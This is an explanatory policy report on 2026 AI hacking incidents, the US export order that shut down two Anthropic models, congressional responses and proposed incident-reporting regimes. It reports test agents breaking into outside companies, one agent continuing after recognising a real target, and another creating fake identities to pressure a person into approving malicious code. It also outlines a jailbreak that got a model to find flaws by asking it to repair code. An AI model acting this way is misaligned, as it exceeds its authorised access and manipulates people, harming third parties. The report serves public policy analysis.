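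In early August, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, as Willison (2026) noted. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also declared a security incident over its own tests. One of its agents had created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

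Several of these incidents happened months before July, so the run of disclosures doesn't show that AI agents suddenly became more dangerous that summer. The run occurred partly because OpenAI's announcement led at least one competitor to look for incidents. These checks were useful, but because they were voluntary, nobody knows how many incidents there have been. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, raised this concern at the September hearing.

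### Letters, hearings and draft bills

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was among the first lawmakers to respond. By 22 July he had called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). On 3 August a House cybersecurity panel asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*, 2026).

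Pressure from both parties grew in September. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that on 10 September Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, while Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the incident and published a detailed report. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

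Hawley, who chaired the hearing on 30 September, said that Altman had declined to attend. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried about competition and said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate freely in its economy.

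In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House science adviser and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They wanted federal agencies to test models more rigorously, set safety standards and make more use of AI in defence, Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. On 17 November they wrote to Clayton again, asking for security standards for AI agents and faster work on defensive tools for banks, hospitals and utilities. Clayton had not commented on that letter by the next day, according to Greig and Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI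 cyber systems*.

On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety. That same day, three members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). On 2 December, at the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) hearing, Democrats promised investigations and new rules once they took control of the House in January.

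The table gives the legal position of the main proposals in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Set up federal oversight of frontier models | Bill, not enacted |
| Kill-switch bill | Require a way to shut down advanced AI systems | Bill, not enacted |
| Sanders and Casar's plan | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | Not enacted |
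| Hawley's liability plan | Make developers answer for damage by their AI agents | Not enacted |
| Cantwell and Rounds's letters | Ask for testing, standards and defensive tools | Requests that bind nobody |
| SAFE AI Act | Require safety frameworks and disclosure of automated AI research, with civil penalties | Outline only |

In the four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress placed no new duty on AI developers. By comparison, it passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

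Congress already had a proposal before the Hugging Face incident, a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late July their FRONTIER Act had been introduced as H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). In October, Hashim wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the policy window "feels wide open". In Kingdon's theory, an open window and a ready proposal make new policy possible but don't guarantee it.

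### From loss of control to misuse

Lawmakers soon used the incidents to argue for action on misuse as well. The House caucus cited the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as reasons for its existence, but in its launch statement it warned of "catastrophic misuse" as well as loss of control (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). By November, lawmakers could also cite more cases of actual misuse. Cantwell and Rounds mentioned AI-assisted intrusions in Japan. Days earlier, the FBI had issued an urgent warning about ARTEX, the program behind the attacks on South Korean finance. According to Greig and Smalley, attackers had used it dozens of times in Japan, South Korea and the United States.

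A law written in response to one kind of incident may do little about the other. A rule that made OpenAI seal off its test environments would not have hindered the person who attacked South Korean financial firms with models that anyone could already use. A requirement to report incidents, or to let outsiders test a model before release, could help with both. The Hugging Face incident is therefore most likely to help prevent misuse if legislators choose broad duties over narrow rules about testing.

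The incident also gave people an argument for fewer restrictions. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like hacking. The company instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. His company's business depends on open models, but the safeguards had blocked legitimate defensive work. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued that American policy should support open models good enough to replace the Chinese ones.

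Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models anyway, and thought this would force them to provide cyberdefence themselves. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asked for something similar in an open letter, described in The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The letter called on governments to help coordinate and fund the defence. The only new task it gave AI developers was to supply their best models to organisations such as hospitals.

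### Whether existing law is enough

At the December hearing, the Republican congressman Eric Burlison said he wanted to find out where "existing laws are inadequate" before considering new ones. He pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and to laws on fraud and theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the goals and supervised the runs. He said the law could require those people to take reasonable care, and he urged agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to use the powers they had.

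Much of the evidence supports Chilson's account of the causes. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their tests without the safeguards they put on public products. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner. That partner, Irregular, also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models broke into other companies. Better checks at a single contractor might have prevented several incidents. But the models' own behaviour also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after its reasoning showed that it had recognised a real company's systems, while a newer research model stopped when it found that its target was real.

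Chilson's point about human decisions is compatible with new rules, because a law can bind only people and organisations and has the best chance of preventing failures that come from their decisions. The case for new rules depends on whether existing laws cover those decisions, and the hacking law may not. Johnson explains that a criminal case under that law requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the incidents nobody had told the agents to break in. Hawley has suggested changing the law so that developers can be criminally liable.

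Civil law offers more. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators in September that people harmed by AI agents might bring claims for negligence or defective products. But he expected "a lot of confusing case law" and urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays without proof that it was careless. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to order the company to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

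The case for relying on existing law is stronger for misuse in one respect, because somebody who sends an AI agent to break into a bank intends the break-in, so the hacking law covers the attacker. Police may never catch someone abroad, though. Ordinary security can also stop attacks. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos told the September hearing about an attacker who used AI to try thousands of passwords on the systems of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Existing law leaves unclear how much responsibility a developer has when a stranger uses its model to commit a crime.

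Burlison also objected that a regulation can take two or three years to develop, and that the technology will have changed by then. At the pace Narayan reported to Parliament, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 150-fold in three years. That is a good reason not to write today's test scores into a law, but it is a weaker objection to a duty to report break-ins, which would make as much sense for a much more capable model.

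### Companies rehearse a public revolt

Some AI executives are planning for a much worse event. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios in October, reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing for a possible backlash from the public and politicians after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company prepares for a range of scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

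Curi reports that the companies' planning is mainly an effort to educate members of Congress. Executives believed that regulation had "no chance of passing right now", but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. This is sensible, since a bill that is ready on the day of an attack has an advantage over one written afterward, but a company hoping to capture the regulator would do the same.

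The companies' planners also assumed that Democrats would try to shut down AI quickly and would struggle to do it. The American economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The kill-switch bill has support from both parties and some of the industry, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. One Democratic aide was more confident that Congress would act, and pointed to the parties' cooperation during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. Those crises hurt people across the country, which no AI incident has yet done.

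### What voters were angry about

Americans already disliked AI before the Hugging Face incident. *The Coming AI Backlash*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations before July, cites polling in which 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. McGuire expected lost jobs to turn this into political pressure, and noted that state legislators had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. He also warned that the longer Congress waited, the more likely it was to respond to a crisis with hasty rules that would neither protect the public nor keep American companies competitive.

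By the midterm elections of November 2026, the most visible grievance about AI was the building of data centres, the large computer facilities that AI companies need. In a Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) dates the survey to May. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) dates it to March and adds that 72% of respondents cited the environment or their quality of life. Both dates precede the Hugging Face incident, and the question was not about hacking or weapons.

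Voters in ten states also decided on local limits on data centres. Slade and colleagues, writing for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, report that 44 of 47 measures passed, with 77% of about 266,000 votes in favour. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026), published four days earlier, reported that 40 of 41 had passed. In both counts, the limits were very popular where they were on the ballot, but those places had only a tiny share of the country's voters.

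Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) thinks anger over data centres helped them (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's political funds lost. In South Carolina, the Republican senator had received $4.5 million in AI industry money, and her opponent ran advertisements saying she cared more about a data centre than about the cost of living.

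Newsweek, which scored every member of Congress on AI policy, found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were "boosters" of AI. This is limited evidence that their support for AI contributed to their defeats, because Newsweek doesn't report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Approval of President Trump, living costs and corruption were also major issues in the campaign.

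In the same scores, Newsweek found a wide gap between the parties on data centres but similar average positions on safety, regulation and national security. By this measure, AI safety is not yet a divisive issue like gun control, where disasters rarely produce legislation.

### Why attention ran ahead of the law

The simple model of blame from earlier fits these months fairly well. An official has little reason to take on an industry when somebody else will get most of the blame, and after July the obvious one to blame was OpenAI. Nobody had died, and the victim was on good terms with the company responsible. Lawmakers could show concern by sending a letter or holding a hearing, without having to vote for a rule with costs. Congress also often stops at this stage. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards over three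 years, and little came of it.

Governments took some practical steps in 2026, but the link to the Hugging Face incident is uncertain or absent. The most forceful federal action that summer, temporary export controls on two Anthropic models, came in June. In September British ministers announced funding for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, a step that imposed no new duties on companies. Concern in Congress grew for several reasons, including Anthropic's release in April of a model with alarming hacking abilities and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher in September.

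The events of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against the idea that any widely reported AI incident will quickly produce binding rules in the United States. They are much weaker evidence of what would follow an attack that cut off a city's water. It is also early to judge the effect of the smaller incidents, because Congress did not pass its oil pollution law until the year after the Exxon Valdez spill. The new Congress will have a Democratic majority in both chambers, but Trump can veto its bills, and Smalley describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI.

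If Congress passes a law in 2027, its contents should help show which pressure mattered. Requirements for outside testing and incident reports, like those witnesses asked for in December, would suggest that the break-ins had an effect. Limits on data centres or help for people who lose their jobs would suggest that Congress was responding to grievances voters had before the Hugging Face incident became known. Those measures would do almost nothing to stop misuse.

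## The US order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026

Congress placed no new duty on AI developers in 2026, but in June the executive branch took two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours, without needing a new law. This was a month before the Hugging Face break-in became public, and nobody had reported an attack that used either model. Officials said they feared misuse, and they acted against Anthropic, which the government had been fighting for months. The episode bears on all three arguments: whether governments should act on a worst case, what makes them act, and whether precaution serves other ends.

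### From a limited release to a worldwide shutdown

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Access was limited to members of Project Glasswing, initially Anthropic and 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. Their task was to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

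Security officials grew more uneasy as access widened. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that about 40 more American software companies gained access, and that the government then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. According to The Washington Post, officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next launch.

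President Trump first chose a milder, voluntary approach. In his executive order of 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he told agencies to design a scheme under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The NSA would decide which models qualified, with the help of a classified test of their cyber abilities. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also stated that its section on testing did not authorise compulsory licences.

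Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to vetted Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

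Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

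The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone.

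On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promises the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

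### Why a rule about foreigners reached everyone

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have needed to know the nationality of every user in the United States, and it had no reliable way to check. The order took effect immediately, covered the company's own foreign employees and carried criminal penalties, so shutting off the models was the only sure way to comply.

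The legal scholar Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that officials probably wanted the models shut off for everyone and used the most readily available tool. Their first request was reportedly for a voluntary withdrawal, which would have affected Americans too. But the United States has no law for recalling an AI model the way a regulator can recall a drug. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, so officials would have struggled to use it to stop a release.

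Export control was also quick. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that a private letter to one company, unlike an export licence, does not need sign-off from other departments. The letter to Anthropic could take the models offline only because both were closed.

The order was poorly suited to the danger it was meant to address. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But his order applied to a Canadian hospital's security staff and not to an American criminal. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated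 an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Justified precaution or false alarm

The case for the order starts with Mythos's hacking ability. It was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking, and Anthropic had said such models were too dangerous for general release. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would have had the abilities that the company was keeping from the public. Tom's Hardware also mentions a report that a Chinese group had already gained access to the model. David Sacks, the presidential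 adviser, wrote that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable. The order was also easy to reverse, so it meets Sunstein's test of keeping options open better than a permanent ban would.

Most of the public technical evidence points the other way. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the Commerce Department could not switch off.

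Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, thought the technique was ordinary defensive work. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, explains that Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but would repair faulty code, which required it to find the problems first. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that defenders were losing a valuable tool while other models could do similar work.

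Anthropic ran the tests and chose the reviewer, and it had a great deal of money at stake. Its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a technique for finding minor flaws but left out the code for exploiting one. But Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. This account of their view is secondhand, but those officials had no obvious reason to help Anthropic.

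In the break-even formula, this dispute is mainly about the share of the damage that the shutdown would avert, rather than the chance of an attack. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack would cause $10 billion in damage, and the shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million. If the shutdown would avert half of the damage, it was worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack in those weeks was above 10%. If it would avert only 1%, because attackers could use another model, it saved at most $100 million and was not worthwhile even if an attack was certain.

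Officials could not be sure on 12 June which case they faced, and a pause of a few days to find out would have been defensible. An eighteen-day shutdown is harder to justify by the jailbreak alone. Anthropic had made its first comparison with other models by the evening of the shutdown, and government testers could have repeated it quickly. The jailbreak was probably a false alarm. The fear that a foreign intelligence service would get hold of Mythos 5 may have been better founded, but a flaw in Fable's safeguards was weak evidence that this would happen.

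The Hugging Face break-in the next month showed that worries about AI hacking were reasonable in general, but it involved OpenAI's models, so it is not evidence about Fable's safeguards.

A government that had planned for this worst case would have decided beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown, but no such standard existed. Afterwards Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, though it might score high on ease of discovery because it was so simple. An official who considered only its simplicity could easily have overestimated how serious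 it was.

### Acting before a disaster

The US government acted on a report from a company's researchers, which is hard to explain if only a major incident can force governments to act. The earlier model of blame offers a possible explanation. Once Jassy had spoken to Bessent, officials could no longer claim that nobody had warned them, so they would have faced more blame if someone had later used Fable in an attack on a bank. Acting probably also carried little political risk, because the order named only one company, which the administration already disliked. No public record shows that officials reasoned this way, but it would explain why they moved so fast.

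### The complaint from Europe

European politicians quickly took the order as an attempt to keep the best AI for Americans. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The French legislator Philippe Latombe called the order a "kill switch". Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said it showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty. A former US official told The New York Times that it was "absurd" to let China buy advanced American chips while barring Canadians from using a model inside the United States.

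Christakis had criticised the nationality rule, but he thinks the charge that the order was a deliberate attack on Europe is wrong. Americans lost the models too, and the US government seems to have been content with that. If it had wanted an advantage over its allies, it would have kept the models running at home.

The gradual return of Mythos 5 fits the complaint better. Every organisation on Lutnick's list of 26 June was American, so for a time American companies could use the model to repair their software while European companies could not. At a G7 summit that month, Lutnick had already proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the best American models, as Marta Granados Hernández writes for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. Officials may simply have started with the organisations they knew best, but allies now had reason to fear that the United States would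 treat access as a favour it could grant or withdraw.

There is less evidence that a competitor used the order to raise Anthropic's costs. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. The names of the other companies that called the administration are not public, and some of those companies may compete with Anthropic.

### The feud with the administration

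The argument that the June order was retaliation starts with a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon made Anthropic the first American company to be declared a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its models in their work for the Pentagon.

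The courts have split over this dispute. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law, because it accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Neither ruling was about the June export order, but the California ruling makes it harder to dismiss retaliation as a motive for that order.

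Remarks by people close to the June decision also suggest anger. One person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after this, and a source complained about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness". According to Kahn, Axios also quoted an official who objected to Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether her analysis was right.

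Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute was the motive, according to the blogger Manton Reece (2026), who replies that the mistrust surely had some influence. That seems about right. If officials had only wanted to punish Anthropic, they would have had little reason to approve the 111 organisations on its list in the spring, or to lift the controls after 18 days. Anthropic's engineers were also reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign targets. Mistrust more plausibly affected how officials responded to the jailbreak, when they gave Anthropic little benefit of the doubt and little time.

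On 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Officials' concerns therefore extended beyond Anthropic, but they gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. One explanation for the difference is favouritism. Another is that OpenAI agreed to limit its release before launch, whereas officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw a model people were already using.

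### What the shutdown cost

The most certain harm was the interruption in service. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks, as was Mythos 5, except to the American organisations that regained access after 14 days. Anthropic's older models kept working. The service was also slightly worse when it returned, because the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic has not said how many more.

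Nobody has published a figure for lost revenue. Anthropic warned investors that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The research company FutureSearch estimated that the ban had lowered a pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value to about $627 billion, and that lifting the ban raised it to about $720 billion. Its central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These estimates come from a single forecaster, but they suggest that the order mattered mostly as a sign of what the government might do next.

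Predictions about customers are even less certain. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, expects European and Asian buyers to turn to Chinese models because nobody can suddenly withdraw an open model. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) are confident that the Chinese company Z.ai was responding to the shutdown when it released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. The order may have influenced the date and the advertising, but Z.ai must have built most of the model earlier.

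Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of usage on the OpenRouter marketplace in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. The order was less than three weeks old when they published, so it can explain very little of that growth. To measure the order's effect, researchers would need to compare how many foreign customers left Anthropic after 12 June with how many left other American developers.

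### What remains secret

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with 12 questions. They asked whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, when it first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The table lists the missing facts that would most help to distinguish between the interpretations.

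| Missing fact | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Any comparison of Fable with other models before 12 June | A unique ability would support precaution; the lack of any comparison would support a false alarm |
| What officials told Anthropic before the deadline | Sacks's account is fair only if the company knew what it was refusing to fix |
| Intelligence about Chinese access to the models | It could justify the order even if the jailbreak was trivial |
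| Which other companies called, and what they wanted | Requests from rivals would support an economic motive |
| Officials' messages about the Pentagon dispute | They could confirm retaliation or make it much less likely |

Kessler left most of this open when he testified in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When legislators asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if the evaluation was about what Mythos could do if misused, but then the department had less reason to withdraw Fable.

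Some of the evidence may need to stay classified, such as the source of a report about Chinese hackers. There is less reason to classify the comparison between models, because Anthropic has already published its own and Kimi K2.7 was available for anyone to test.

Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme. A developer that declines to take part therefore risks a letter like Lutnick's. If the bureau sends one to a company on good terms with the White House, over a jailbreak no worse than Amazon's, the view that the Anthropic order was retaliation will look much weaker.

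## Rules agreed before an incident

In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models offline after a report of a jailbreak, without any agreed standard. People who want governments to plan for the worst and people who fear protectionism can both object to acting without a standard, and both might accept rules written before anyone knows whose model will be involved. They can still disagree about whether such rules would work once officials are frightened or want to favour someone.

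### A regime for national security incidents

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an American law under which developers would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This document would argue, using test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. After release, any event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. Nuclear regulation already works this way. In 2024 an American power plant reported that a backup containment system had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming.

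In the second phase, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate an emergency response if needed. In the third, the agency could investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's records, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega illustrates this with an attacker who uses a model to prepare spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to particular people) against staff at an electricity grid. This counts as an incident because the developer had claimed that its safeguards would prevent such use. The developer blocks the attacker and phones the agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not yet happened and gives the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days later it starts an investigation and finds that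 the attacker used a new trick to get past the model's filter. It then orders developers to cover spear-phishing in their national security cases and to test new models against similar tricks before release.

The example suits the proposal well because the developer could see what the attacker was doing. The same attack might go unnoticed if it came from an open-weight model on a private computer, and Ortega leaves those models to later research. The proposal also applies only to publicly deployed systems, so it probably would not have covered the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

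Developers could also reduce the number of incidents they had to report by claiming very little. Ortega suggests the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims. That would close the loophole, but it would also give the agency something close to a licensing power, because it could reject cases before release.

In June, this regime would have given officials better information. If Anthropic had claimed that Fable's safeguards were robust, it would have had to report the jailbreak, and the agency could have compared Fable with other models. But Ortega doesn't specify when an emergency response is justified or how to keep the agency's orders proportionate, so officials could still have overreacted.

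### When an incident needs an international response

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a threshold for international action. Officials would assess an incident against eight criteria, then escalate it, issue an alert or discard it. Escalation means countries need to coordinate their response, and an alert means they should share information or offer help.

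Three kinds of event would trigger escalation immediately, even if nobody had yet suffered harm:

- A model has given someone expert-level help in making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- A developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.

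The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar list, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox.

For everything else, officials would rate the harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Gomez and colleagues give two different thresholds for escalating an incident. The shorter version of their framework requires both a rating of at least 4 and harm that is spreading across borders. In the full version, either a rating of 4 or confirmed harm in two countries is enough. The shorter version is more practical, because AI-assisted fraud harms people in many countries every day and the full version would require officials to escalate a great many minor crimes.

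Officials would assess incidents together when the incidents shared a cause and happened within about 30 to 90 days of each other, depending on the kind of cause. This would help with campaigns like the one against South Korean finance, in which no single break-in was a disaster. Officials would not need to know whether anyone intended the harm, which is sensible because investigators can rarely tell at first.

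Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten cases. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. They discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Amazon's jailbreak met none of the three immediate triggers and had caused no known harm, so it would probably have led to an alert at most.

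Under the framework, when officials lack information, such as whether a harm is permanent, they should start with the worst estimate that fits the evidence and revise it later. This is a good rule for deciding whether to warn other countries, but it would be riskier for deciding whether to shut down a model, because the downsides of a shutdown begin at once and officials may be slow to revise their first estimate.

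Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institution would make these decisions. Spotting a pattern across several companies requires a central body that can see all their reports, and no such body has international authority over AI. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing incidents, which would make national reports easier to compare. But if the American and Chinese governments rated the same incident differently, neither document provides a way to decide whose rating would count.

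### Reporting duties already in law

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since 2 August 2025, and it allows the European Commission to fine them from 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

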